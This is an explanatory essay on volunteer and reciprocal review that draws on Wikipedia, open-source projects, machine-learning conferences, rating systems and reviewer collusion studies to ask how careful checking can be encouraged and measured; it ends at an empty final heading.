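# Reciprocal and volunteer review, and what it teaches about distributed AI evaluation

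## What reciprocal and volunteer review are

Volunteer review is the checking of someone else's work without pay or obligation. Reciprocal review is a looser term for arrangements in which reviewers also need their own work reviewed, so that reviewing and being reviewed depend on each other in some way. Wikipedia, open-source software and scientific publishing all rely heavily on one or the other, and so does much of distributed AI evaluation. In distributed evaluation, many people or organisations outside the developer test AI systems, and no single body does all the checking.

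In a careful review, the reviewer does the checking that would reveal a serious flaw if there were one. Rubber-stamping means approving work without doing that checking, whatever the reviewer writes afterwards. Both definitions concern the reviewer's checking rather than the verdict. A careful reviewer will often approve, since most sound submissions deserve it, and work approved without checking will often happen to be fine.

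### Five settings

*How Did They Build the Free Encyclopedia?* (Ren, Zhang and Kraut, 2023) describes Wikipedia as a free encyclopedia that volunteer editors write together. An editor who thinks an article has reached a certain standard, such as "good article" status, can nominate it. Another editor, who did not help write it, then checks it against published criteria and passes or fails it.

In open-source software, anyone may read the source code and propose a change. Other contributors read the proposal and point out mistakes, and a maintainer, who has authority over that part of the project, decides whether to accept it. *Why Does Code Review Work for Open Source Software Communities?*, by Alami, Cohn and Wasowski, describes how customs vary between projects. Linux kernel developers review changes on mailing lists, while at CKAN, a data-publishing platform, one to four community members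 review each change on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Authors submit papers by a common deadline. Several reviewers comment on each paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it, the authors may reply, and a chair decides.

Red-teaming means looking for an AI system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. At a public red-teaming event, many participants do this within a set time and submit the failures they find. An adjudicator reviews the participants' submissions and decides which are valid.

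A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Some benchmarks take their questions from many outside contributors. Someone then has to check that each question makes sense and that its official answer is right, because a model that answers correctly loses points if the official answer is wrong.

### Why review is hard to sustain

In *Scientific sinkhole*, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023) asked 308 people who had reviewed for scientific journals how long it took them. The median answer was four hours for a first review and two for reviewing a revised paper. These figures are rough, because respondents came mostly through social media and estimated their own hours, but they give the right order of magnitude for this kind of review. In *A billion-dollar donation*, Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated from public data that journal reviewers worldwide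 spent more than 100 million hours reviewing in 2020.

Reviewing mostly benefits people other than the reviewer. The author gets corrections and readers get something they can trust, while the reviewer gets an early look at the work and perhaps some thanks. Seven in eight of the people who answered LeBlanc and colleagues' question about compensation had never received any. Submitting work is also often easier than reviewing it. The Signpost (2016), Wikipedia's community newspaper, pointed out that nominating an article takes little effort compared with reviewing one, and that the backlog (submissions waiting for a reviewer) grows whenever editors close reviews more slowly than new nominations arrive. An undated copy of Wikipedia's page on good article initiatives puts the backlog at 730 of the 830 nominations then listed.

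The third difficulty is that outsiders can hardly tell whether a review was any good. A reviewer could write "Well sourced, clearly written, pass" after four hours of checking or after four minutes. Scientists have no agreed standard for judging a review, according to Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) in *The present and future of peer review*. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) assess ten common review criteria by whether anyone could establish the right answer at the time of the decision. They count only one as fairly reliable, whether the paper reports everything it should. They place technical correctness in a middle group, because deeper errors may surface only years later, and they think no reliable answer exists yet for novelty and importance. Theirs is a position paper that bases this classification on argument, and the classification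 fits some settings better than others. For example, a second person can often run a code change or repeat an attack on an AI model, but nobody can check a judgment of a paper's importance that way.

Righi and Takács (2016), in *The Miracle of Peer Review and Development in Science*, combine these difficulties in an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many artificial scientists follow simple rules for writing papers and reviewing each other's work. A high-effort review takes time away from research and always judges the paper's quality correctly, while a low-effort review takes no time and accepts or rejects the paper with equal probability. The editor cannot tell which kind of review they received. Without further incentives, reviewers do best by making low effort, and once reviews are random, authors have little reason to put effort into their papers either. Righi and Takács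 call this a double social dilemma because both reviewers and authors face a choice in which what is best for each individual is bad for everyone. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about the time reviews take and how scientists are rewarded. Real reviewers often do take care, and the model offers a way to study why.

### Four arrangements

Communities get reviews done in several ways, and the names for these ways are confusing. It helps to ask who owes a review to whom, and whether the person reviewed can do anything to the reviewer in return.

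In volunteer review, nobody owes anyone a review. For example, Maria, a Wikipedia editor who likes bridges, sees a nominated article about a bridge and reviews it.

In a direct exchange, the person reviewed can reward or punish the reviewer. For example, Maria and Tom both have articles waiting for review, so they agree to review each other's. Tom can then be as strict or lenient with Maria's article as she was with his, even if they never discuss doing so. Two programmers who regularly approve each other's code changes are in the same position.

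A review duty is a rule that anyone who submits work must review someone else's. Wikipedia calls its version "quid pro quo", and machine-learning conferences call theirs "reciprocal reviewing". Despite these names, two people need not review each other's work. Suppose Maria nominates an article and the rule requires one review from her. She reviews an article by Ines, whom she has never met, and Karl reviews Maria's. Maria has fulfilled her duty without trading reviews with either of them.

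Theorists of cooperation make much the same distinction. *Cooperation dynamics of generalized reciprocity in state-based social dilemmas* (2018) defines *direct reciprocity* as "help someone who has helped you before" and *generalized reciprocity* as "help anyone if helped by someone". A review duty is roughly generalized reciprocity with enforcement. The paper also defines *indirect reciprocity* as "help someone who is helpful", which rewards people for their record of helping others.

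People also follow these rules without any enforcement. Some Wikipedia editors publicly pledge to review another article whenever someone reviews theirs, which is generalized reciprocity. One version of the pledge gives priority to nominations from editors who have also pledged, which adds indirect reciprocity. An academic interviewed for *Motivations and barriers to engaging in peer review* (Fernandes, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) felt similarly: "Others review my work, so I feel committed to reviewing theirs." This is still volunteer review, since nothing happens to people who don't follow through.

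*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) notes that the kinds of reciprocity are distinct in concept but intertwined in practice. A duty to review can easily turn from one kind into another. If submitters may choose whose work they review, Maria and Tom can satisfy the rule by reviewing each other's articles, which is a direct exchange. Whether the duty is still owed to strangers therefore depends on who assigns the reviews.

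A review circle prevents direct swaps of reviews. Each member reviews another's work, but no two members review each other. For example, Maria reviews Tom, Tom reviews Ines, Ines reviews Karl, and Karl reviews Maria. A circle needs at least three people, and Wikipedia's good article circles use four. The stated reason for avoiding mutual reviews is to reduce the pressure to pass an article. The Wikipedia page on the circles contrasts them with "quid pro quo" and horse trading, which it says can produce quick approvals and complacency. Here "quid pro quo" means a swap of favours, not the duty that has the same name elsewhere on the site. A circle can't rule out all repayment, because Tom may later review another of Maria's nominations.

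### When careful checking pays

A short inequality gives the conditions under which a self-interested reviewer would do the work. The reviewer checks carefully when

b + aF > c

where c is the cost of checking, b is the reviewer's own benefit from having checked, a is the chance that someone catches a careless review, and F is what the reviewer loses in that case. The reasoning takes one step. A careful reviewer ends up with b − c. A careless one saves the time but faces an expected loss of aF, so ends up with −aF. Checking is the better choice when b − c is greater than −aF, which rearranges to the inequality above.

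All the quantities except a must be in the same unit, such as hours. Suppose careful checking takes a conference reviewer four hours (c = 4), and the reviewer learns enough from the paper to consider one of those hours well spent (b = 1). Suppose also that the reviewer would work a full 40-hour week to avoid the conference's penalty for careless reviewing (F = 40). The reviewer then has a reason to check carefully only if 1 + 40a exceeds 4, so the chance of detection, a, must exceed 3/40, or 7.5%. With no chance of detection, the benefit of checking is three hours less than the time it takes.

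The threshold moves quickly with the other numbers. If the penalty is worth only 10 hours, a must exceed 30%. If it is worth three hours or less, even certain detection is too weak. A reviewer who gets more than four hours' worth of benefit from the work needs no policing at all. (Strictly, c is the extra time that checking takes over rubber-stamping. The four hours in the survey also cover writing and proofreading the report, some of which a careless reviewer would do anyway.)

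Research on peer grading, where students mark each other's assignments, contains an earlier and more formal version of the model. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses a scheme in which a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, re-marks a random sample of the work. Students whose marks are checked receive a reward that depends on their agreement with the trusted grader, and the others receive a fixed reward. The lowest checking rate at which effort is worthwhile is the cost of effort divided by the difference, when a check happens, between the expected rewards of a careful student and a careless one. That difference corresponds to F, and b is zero. With c = 4 and F = 40, the rate is 10%. The fixed reward drops out because careful and careless students both receive it. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) makes the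 related point that the incentive for effort falls linearly as the probability of a spot check falls, so halving a halves aF.

The chance of detection, a, is harder to raise than it looks. Someone has to audit reviews by repeating part of the work or finding other evidence that the reviewer did it. An audit may miss carelessness, so a is the share of reviews audited multiplied by the chance that an audit exposes a careless one. If that chance is one half, the conference in the example has to audit 15% of reviews to reach 7.5% detection. If the audit only compares verdicts and nine submissions in ten are sound, a reviewer who approves everything unread will agree with the auditor nine times in ten, and the conference would have to audit 75% of reviews. Gao and colleagues make the general point with essays, which a student can mark by glancing at length, formatting and grammar without reading.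 The more closely such a guess matches the trusted mark, the weaker the incentive to read.

Audits also take time from people who are already scarce. If 7.5% of reviews are audited, a thousand reviews need 75 audits, or 300 hours if each audit takes four hours, as long as a first review. In *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015) study a scheme in which the instructor re-grades a fraction of submissions and penalises students whose marks differ from the instructor's. They conclude that the simple form of this scheme suits classes of up to a few hundred students, because the instructor's work has to grow in proportion to the class.

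The arrangements differ in which terms they change. A review duty by itself changes none of them. It brings in reviews, but a careless review fulfills the duty as well as a careful one. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026), which proposes a journal where authors review papers instead of paying fees, acknowledges the same limit in its credits, which reward any submitted review, whether or not it is useful. A duty may also change who reviews, because submitters with little to gain from reviewing must still hand in something, when as volunteers they could have stayed away.

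In a direct exchange, a reviewer who checks carefully risks losing the other person's goodwill. If Maria values Tom's goodwill at 10 hours, and careful checking has a one-in-five chance of leading to a verdict that loses it, she should add two hours to c. With the other numbers unchanged, the required chance of detection rises from 7.5% to 12.5%. A review circle removes most of those two extra hours, but it doesn't raise a.

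The chance of a careless review being detected can also depend on its verdict. In Righi and Takács's model, a paper's true quality becomes known only if it is published, so a careless rejection is safer for the reviewer than a careless approval. A reviewer who fears only detection would therefore lean towards rejecting, while one who fears the author would lean towards approving.

### What the inequality leaves out

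Many reviewers would check carefully even if the inequality predicted that they wouldn't. The 21 open-source contributors whom Alami and colleagues interviewed mentioned passion for the project and care for its quality, as well as learning and reputation. The 27 health-science academics in Fernandes and colleagues' study mentioned professional responsibility and the satisfaction of helping behind the scenes. Such interviews can show that these motives exist, but not how much checking they produce. One could count professional pride as part of b, which is harmless for some purposes, but if b is adjusted to fit whatever reviewers do, the inequality no longer predicts anything. Pride may also depend on the other terms, since a reviewer who used to check work out of conscience may resent being audited.

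The model also leaves out skill. It treats checking as something a reviewer either does or does not do, but a willing reviewer who lacks the right statistics can spend four hours on a paper and still miss an error that invalidates it. If an auditor mistakes this honest failure for carelessness and penalises the reviewer, the incentive weakens, because effort no longer protects reviewers from the penalty. The inequality assumes that auditors can already tell the two apart, which is a measurement problem it does not address.

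The value of c also varies. The tenth review of the month is a greater burden than the first, and one academic in Fernandes and colleagues' study described reviewing late at night or at weekends, after teaching, supervision and grant writing. Finally, the inequality describes a single reviewer working alone on one piece of work. When several people review the same submission, each may rely on the others to check it.

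## How careful review is told apart from rubber-stamping

Suppose ten of 100 submissions have a serious flaw. A reviewer who never checks anything approves all 100. A reviewer who catches 60% of the flaws rejects six and approves 94. It would be hard to tell from the approval rates alone, 100% and 94%, which reviewer was checking the submissions.

Careful review is harder to tell apart from rubber-stamping when a reviewer has done only a few reviews. If each submission has a 10% chance of being flawed, the careful reviewer approves each one with probability 0.94, and so has about a 54% chance (0.94^10) of approving ten in a row. Approval rates also depend on who submits, since work by experienced authors deserves approval more often. And a reviewer could match the 94% approval rate by rejecting six of every hundred submissions at random, which would catch fewer than one of the ten flawed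 ones on average.

Now plant 20 known flaws, one in each of 20 submissions. The reviewer who never checks finds none, and the careful one finds about 12. (The test needs some sound submissions as well, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise look perfect.)

### Speed, length and ratings

Review time is informative mainly when it is very short. A reviewer who spends four minutes on a long proof can't have checked it, but one who spends four hours may just have left the file open. In a randomized trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, trained reviewers found more major errors than untrained ones without taking noticeably longer, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, gives the averages as 117 minutes with training and about 109 without. Individual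 times varied by far more than this difference, with a standard deviation of around 70 minutes.

The number of comments is also a poor measure of how careful a review was. Ten remarks about spelling outnumber one about a fatal error, and a programmer who approves code without comment may have found nothing wrong or may not have looked. Reviewers' own confidence doesn't help much either. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier computer science experiment that found no correlation between reviewers' stated confidence or expertise and the quality of their reviews.

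One could instead ask people to read the reviews and rate them. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023). They lengthened real reviews without adding new useful information, by repeating the paper's abstract, writing out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as sentences, and stating in advance what each part of the review would do. Other researchers then rated original and lengthened reviews in a randomized trial.

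Raters gave the padded reviews an average of 4.29 on a seven-point scale, against 3.73 for the originals, according to slides from the NeurIPS conference session *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). They also scored the padded versions higher on each of four criteria, using five-point scales. The coverage score rose most, by 0.83, and the substantiation score rose by 0.31 even though the padding added no evidence.

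Because the trial was randomized, the extra length must have caused the difference. A conference that rewarded highly rated reviews would therefore be partly rewarding padding. Raters may still notice real differences in content, which this trial held constant, but a rating alone cannot separate the effect of content from that of length. The problem has persisted since 2022. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, Kim and colleagues found that length partly explained why one group's reviews received slightly higher ratings.

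Authors know their own papers best, but they have an interest in the verdict. The NeurIPS researchers found that authors rated positive reviews more highly, after controlling for other factors. This is an association, not an experimental result. If it reflects gratitude for a good score, letting authors rate their reviewers would bring back some of the pressure of a direct exchange.

### What reviewers find when someone plants the flaws

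Medical journals ran the best-known trials with seeded flaws, which are errors planted in a paper to measure how many each reviewer finds. Godlee and colleagues (1998) sent 420 reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses and got 221 reports back. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight. The trial randomly varied whether reviewers knew who the authors were and whether they had to sign their reports, and neither detectably changed how many weaknesses they found. Reviewers who didn't know the authors' identities were less likely to recommend rejection even though they found about as many weaknesses as the others, which is another reason to distrust approval rates.

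A decade later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed the BMJ training trial in more detail. The trial randomly assigned 607 reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none. Each reviewer was due to assess three papers, and the researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later commentary on peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper and found, on average, about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors. The benefit of training was no longer apparent six months later.

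Medical reviewers found a quarter to a third of the serious errors planted in papers, in trials that are now at least about two decades old. That share doesn't measure how much they checked, because a reviewer who finds two fatal errors already has grounds for rejection and may reasonably stop looking. Planting many errors in one paper therefore makes reviewers look less careful than they are.

A more recent test at a leading machine-learning conference avoided this problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. Reviewers could find the errors without reading an appendix, because they were in the main text. With the cooperation of the program chairs, the variants went through the conference's real review process and received 79 reviews. Kim and colleagues report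 that only one of the 79 identified an inserted flaw.

Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, a student newspaper's account of a talk by Shah, adds that 54 reviewers did not comment on the flawed part and 19 thought it was sound. With the single success, these counts add up to only 74, so they are probably approximate. They suggest that most reviewers did not mention the error, which is consistent with not checking, while a sizeable minority judged the flawed part sound.

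This poor result comes from only one paper and three errors, and the NeurIPS slides list generalizability as an important limitation. At least one of the errors could be found by reading the paper, since GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, found it consistently. The other two may have been too hard. The other 78 reviews were not necessarily rubber stamps, because a reviewer can check an argument and still miss the error in it.

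That ambiguity matters most when judging individuals. If a conference planted one flaw and penalised everyone who missed it, a careful reviewer who catches 60% of flaws would be penalised 40% of the time. If it planted five flaws and penalised only those who missed all five, the careful reviewer's risk would fall to 0.4^5, or about 1%, assuming catches are independent. For a reviewer who catches 30% of flaws, close to the BMJ figures, getting the risk down to 1% would take 13 planted flaws. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2016 wrote about four reviews each, going by the totals in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017). Planted flaws are therefore much better for measuring a whole review process than for identifying one careless reviewer.

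Tests with planted errors measure only whether reviewers catch the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, argued more broadly in Times Higher Education that artificial studies strip peer review of its social context and tend to confirm what their designers already believed. The machine-learning test partly answers this objection because it used a real conference, but its designers still chose the errors.

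Recent seeded-flaw tests have mostly examined AI models instead of people, and they show how much the results depend on which errors are planted. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection generally rose as the planted errors became more blatant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The seven that no system found were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors only in papers that a conference had already accepted, to reduce the chance of penalizing a reviewer who found a genuine mistake but missed the planted one.

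### Sending the same paper to two panels

In duplicate review, which requires no planted errors, two panels assess the same submissions independently and the organisers compare the results. NeurIPS did this in 2014 with 166 papers, a tenth of its submissions. Each committee aimed to accept 23%, or about 38 papers. According to Communications of the ACM's *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, the two sets of accepted papers overlapped by only 43%, or about 16 papers, so each committee rejected more than half of what the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random would have overlapped by 23%, or about nine papers.

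The conference repeated the experiment in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers and that about half of the accepted list would change if the process ran again. Even two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on only 37.5%, because they would both reject most of them.

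The inconsistent decisions in these results don't prove that reviewers were careless, because careful reviewers can disagree too. For example, one committee may value a clever proof more than a useful tool, while another prefers the tool. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody knows which papers a conference should have accepted, and they found that NeurIPS reviewers in 2016 used the rating scale in markedly different ways from what the organisers intended. When a conference accepts only a quarter of its papers, such small differences can determine which papers near the cut-off are accepted.

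Agreement between two panels does not prove that either reviewed the papers carefully. Panels that approve everything unread will agree perfectly, and panels that judge papers by their polish may agree almost as much.

We learn more by comparing the errors the panels found than by comparing their decisions. Suppose Panel A finds ten genuine errors, Panel B finds eight, and four errors are on both lists. B found four of A's ten, which suggests that B catches about 40% of errors. If B's eight errors are 40% of the total, there are about 20 in all. The panels found 14 between them, so about six remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the panels find errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same difficult errors, the true total is higher.

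### Checking again later

Someone can also re-review work after the first review is over. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compared the usual review of 119 reports of medical trials with the judgment of two expert assessors. The experts looked at nine aspects of reporting, including whether the authors had switched the main outcome they set out to measure. The usual process classified an average of 5.03 of the nine correctly, while tossing a coin for each would average 4.5. Early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial, but had a short training module and an online checklist tool, averaged 6.39. The comparison favours the newcomers because their tool directed them to the items being scored, but it suggests that the usual process was not checking those items reliably.

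AI models have made this kind of re-check much easier. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a model to look for objective mistakes in papers that had passed review at NeurIPS and two other machine-learning venues, and found some that could affect how readers interpret the results. But a re-check of published work counts only the errors that survived review. If a published paper has two errors, its reviewers may have caught eight others or none at all. Distinguishing these cases requires the original submission as well as the published version.

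Review failures sometimes come to light without a systematic re-check. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, a Canadian startup, had examined more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found AI-invented citations in at least 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 of these citations. Three to five reviewers had seen each paper, yet two of the citations contained obvious signs of fabrication, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname".

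The conference had told reviewers to flag fake citations, according to its board's statement to Fortune, so their presence in accepted papers is fairly good evidence that reviewers did not routinely check references. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the review. A reviewer may have checked the proofs carefully without reading the bibliography, and the board noted that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. The sample also contains only accepted papers, so it leaves out any that reviewers rejected because they noticed fake citations.

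More serious review failures have involved prominent papers. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) collects cases in which conferences accepted or highlighted research that others later disputed. In one case, a critic showed that a proof assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to establish. A reviewer who worked through the proof would have had a good chance of noticing this. The cases were chosen to argue for a new conference track, so they don't show how common such failures are. Readers also examine celebrated papers more closely than obscure ones, and an error in a paper that nobody tries to use may never be found.

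## Exchanging favours: when reviewer and reviewed can repay each other

A direct exchange, such as two editors swapping reviews or two AI developers testing each other's models, can distort reviews. Reviewers may show *leniency in hope of return*, approving or praising work more than it deserves so that the other person will do the same. They may also keep *silence for fear of retaliation*, withholding a criticism because the other person could respond with one of their own.

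Leniency and silence both push approval rates up, because leniency turns complaints into praise and silence removes them from the count. Suppose 100 people buy from a seller and 20 of them have good reason to complain. If everyone reports honestly, 80% of the ratings are positive. If ten of the unhappy buyers stay silent, 80 of the remaining 90 ratings are positive, or 89%. If another five unhappy buyers leave a positive rating in the hope of getting one back, the share rises to 94% for the same service.

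The cleanest evidence comes from trading sites where buyers and sellers rate each other. These sites can change who sees which rating and when, so researchers can compare what people write under each arrangement.

### eBay

Until spring 2007, eBay posted each rating as soon as a trader submitted it, so whoever rated second could respond to the other's rating. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) analysed about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007 in *Engineering Trust*. Roughly 70% of buyers and of sellers left feedback. If they had decided independently, both would have done so in 49% of sales (0.7 × 0.7), but both did in 64%. Sellers left feedback 87% of the time when the buyer had already done so, and 51% of the time otherwise.

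The two ratings also matched much more closely when the seller rated second (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when the buyer did (0.35). A bad sale can annoy both sides, which would explain some agreement, but not why the agreement depended so heavily on the order. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases.

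Buyer and seller complained about each other in only about 1% of sales where both left feedback. Bolton and colleagues argue that the threat of retaliation distorted feedback more than retaliation itself, because unhappy buyers either kept quiet or waited for the seller to rate them first. They cite Dellarocas and Wood's estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21% of sales. In samples from the United States and Germany, fewer than 2% of buyers' ratings expressed any dissatisfaction. The 21% estimate depends on assumptions about why people leave no feedback, but even half that figure would be well above 2%.

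These patterns are associations, so the researchers also ran a laboratory experiment. They had 192 students trade in simulated auctions for 60 rounds, under one of three feedback systems. Sellers chose the quality of the goods after each auction. Buyers paid automatically, so sellers had nothing to complain about, and any negative rating they gave had to be retaliation. One system copied eBay's. Another had each side rate without seeing the other's rating. The third kept eBay's open ratings but also let buyers add an anonymous rating, which counted toward the seller's average.

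Compared with a copy of eBay's system, both adding an extra buyer rating and making ratings simultaneous led buyers to rate mediocre goods more harshly, and made a seller's score a better guide to quality. A seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality under the copy and about 80% under either alternative. Trading under the copy achieved 47% of the possible value. The extra buyer rating raised this by 27%, while the 16% gain from simultaneous ratings was small enough to be chance. Simultaneous rating also reduced feedback, with buyers leaving it in 68% of sales instead of 80%, and sellers in 34% instead of 60%.

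eBay, which Bolton and colleagues were advising, chose the extra buyer rating. From 2007, buyers could score four aspects of a sale on a five-point scale, and sellers saw only the averages. When a buyer left a negative open rating, the seller retaliated 46.8% of the time. When a buyer gave the lowest detailed scores but a positive open rating, the seller retaliated 0.4% of the time. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest detailed scores did leave a positive open rating.

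This comparison isn't randomized, because buyers chose how to complain. Those who complained only in the detailed scores may have had calmer dealings with the seller. But that seems unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. Although the redesign gave unhappy buyers a safer place to complain, it changed the open ratings very little, so it didn't make them more honest.

### Airbnb

Airbnb tested a different remedy in a randomized experiment on its site. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyses stays that ended in May and June 2014. In the control group, a review appeared as soon as a guest or host submitted it. In the treatment group, reviews stayed hidden until both had submitted one, or until two weeks had passed since checkout, so neither could tailor a review to the one they had received.

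The reviews became slightly more critical. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests' average rating fell by 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star for a rating of 4.7. The share of five-star ratings fell from 74% to 73%. Guests wrote reviews with negative text 12% more often and hosts 17% more often, though only about 3% of hosts' reviews were negative to begin with.

Guests' one-star ratings, however, became 31% less common, which Holtz and Fradkin attribute to reduced retaliation. Open reviews had therefore produced both undeserved praise and undeserved attacks. Hiding reviews reduced both, and the two effects partly cancelled out in the average rating, so its small change understates how much the exchange had distorted individual reviews.

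Hiding reviews discouraged people from writing them in the eBay laboratory, but not in the study by Fradkin and colleagues. There, guests became 39% more likely, and hosts 74% more likely, to write a review within a day of the other party's. The researchers attribute this partly to curiosity, since people had to write their own review to see the other one early. The students in the laboratory had no waiting period to cut short, which may explain why the results differed.

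Although reviews became more candid, Fradkin and colleagues found no reduction in adverse selection, where poor hosts keep attracting guests who can't tell them from good ones. Mantica suggests in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* that the change in ratings may have been too small to affect demand.

Repayment is only one reason ratings are too high. In a second randomized experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of a group of guests who had gone many days without reviewing their stay. The offer raised their review rate by 70% and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. The guests who would otherwise have stayed silent were evidently less satisfied, but they may have been busy rather than afraid of retaliation. On Upwork, a site for freelance work, 80.7% of ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars by 2014. Holtz and Fradkin attribute this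 partly to clients' reluctance to damage a freelancer's livelihood, a reluctance that would remain even if reviews were hidden until both sides had submitted them.

These studies also have a more basic limit as a guide to expert review. A guest already knows whether the shower worked, so the studies measure whether people report what they know. Someone reviewing a proof has to work for hours before they have anything to report or hold back. Fear of retaliation probably reduces this work too, since there's little point in looking for a flaw you don't intend to mention, but neither study tested that. Hiding reviews also only prevents people from reacting to them, so two reviewers can still agree beforehand to be kind to each other.

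### Collusion rings at conferences

Some computer science researchers have secretly arranged favourable reviews for each other's papers. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described one such group, known as a *collusion ring*, in Communications of the ACM. Reviewers at large conferences see the titles and abstracts of anonymous submissions and bid for the papers they would like to review. Members of the ring told each other which papers were theirs, concealed their connections and bid for each other's work. They then wrote very positive reviews and sometimes lobbied the senior reviewers who oversee groups of papers. Members occasionally sent threatening emails to reviewers outside the ring.

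Littman relied on an investigation by the conference's program chairs and did not name the conference, so outsiders can't check the details. Times Higher Education reported that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices, and that many more researchers contacted Littman after his article appeared. These accounts show that rings exist, but not how common they are.

More recently, some reviewers have begun posting on social media to invite strangers to bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. Xing and Brian (2026) describe these posts in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* and use game theory to ask why a stranger would keep such a promise.

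Suppose Maria and Tom promise each other favourable reviews, and the conference assigns each the other's paper. Maria's review can't change what Tom is writing about her paper. Writing a dishonest review that convinces the other reviewers takes extra effort and risks punishment, so she does best to break the promise and review honestly. Tom can reason the same way, and if both expect this, neither has a reason to make the deal. The size of the reward makes no difference, because Maria's reward depends on Tom's review, not hers.

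The deal becomes stable if they expect to repeat it. Let G be the value of receiving a favourable review in each round and W the cost of giving one. Let δ be the chance that the partnership continues to the next round, reduced a little if the partners are impatient. Someone who always keeps the bargain gains G − W per round, which adds up to (G − W)/(1 − δ) over time. Someone who cheats gains G once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

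δ ≥ W/G

If a favourable review is worth 40 hours of work to its recipient and takes 10 hours to give, δ only needs to be 25%. Conference deadlines recur every few months, authors always see their own reviews, and members of a recruitment group can remember who cheated, so strangers can keep a bargain that would otherwise depend on friendship.

This argument assumes that a lenient review burdens the reviewer more than an honest one. That is plausible at a conference, where reviewers must defend their scores to each other. But where a reviewer can approve with a click, leniency saves the hours that checking would take, and W may be negative. Maria and Tom would then approve each other's work even without repeated dealings or a group that remembers cheats. Favourable exchanges should be easiest to sustain where reviewers have to show the least evidence of their work.

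Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 submissions. Collusion between two people raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers, so organisers who looked only at averages would have missed it. The figures depend on assumptions that the researchers couldn't check, because conferences don't release their bidding and assignment records.

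The same secrecy makes it hard to count real rings. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) had no confirmed cases to test their detection method on, so they added artificial collusion to data from a 2021 machine-learning conference. A method that finds artificial rings may miss real ones that behave differently.

### Open swaps in Fedora

Fedora, a free Linux operating system, treats review swaps as normal. Contributors prepare its software as packages, and another contributor reviews each new package before it enters the collection. Jones (2007), in *Review swapsies*, offered to "swap anyone a review for a review" on the project's mailing list. The project now has a forum category for these offers. According to the Fedora Community Blog's *a new way to find a package reviewer*, contributors can answer an existing offer or post their own. The template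 in Fedora's *About the Package Review Swaps category* includes a link to the public review request, a description of the package, and its complexity, which presumably helps people find a swap of similar effort.

The reviews are also public. In *Package review* (jbtrystram, 2022), for example, the reviewer marked checklist items as passed, failed, not applicable or not evaluated, and reported that the package listed a file twice. That review may not have been part of a swap, but it shows the level of detail a later reader can check.

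Other contributors sometimes step in before a swap begins. When a contributor offered to exchange reviews for a "trivial" package, Schwendt (2014), in *Review swap*, replied the same day that the package's version number didn't follow Fedora's guidelines. Mandvekar (2013), in *Review swap*, asked the mailing list for feedback on a completed review, in effect requesting an audit. These are single cases and may be unusual.

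Fedora contributors have disagreed about review swaps, though not necessarily because they suspect leniency. In a discussion quoted in *amending the new package process* (Miller, 2015), one contributor defended swaps: "You help others, they help you." Another objected that swaps penalise people who add packages by making them do a review on top of their packaging work. Miller pointed out that Fedora generally enforces its policies through an initial check. A draft of Fedora's *Package Review Process with Containers* exempts later changes to a package from review, so a problem missed at the start could last a long time.

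No study appears to have compared the flaws found in swapped and unswapped Fedora reviews, so contributors' acceptance of swapping is only weak evidence that it does no harm.

### What makes an exchange harmful

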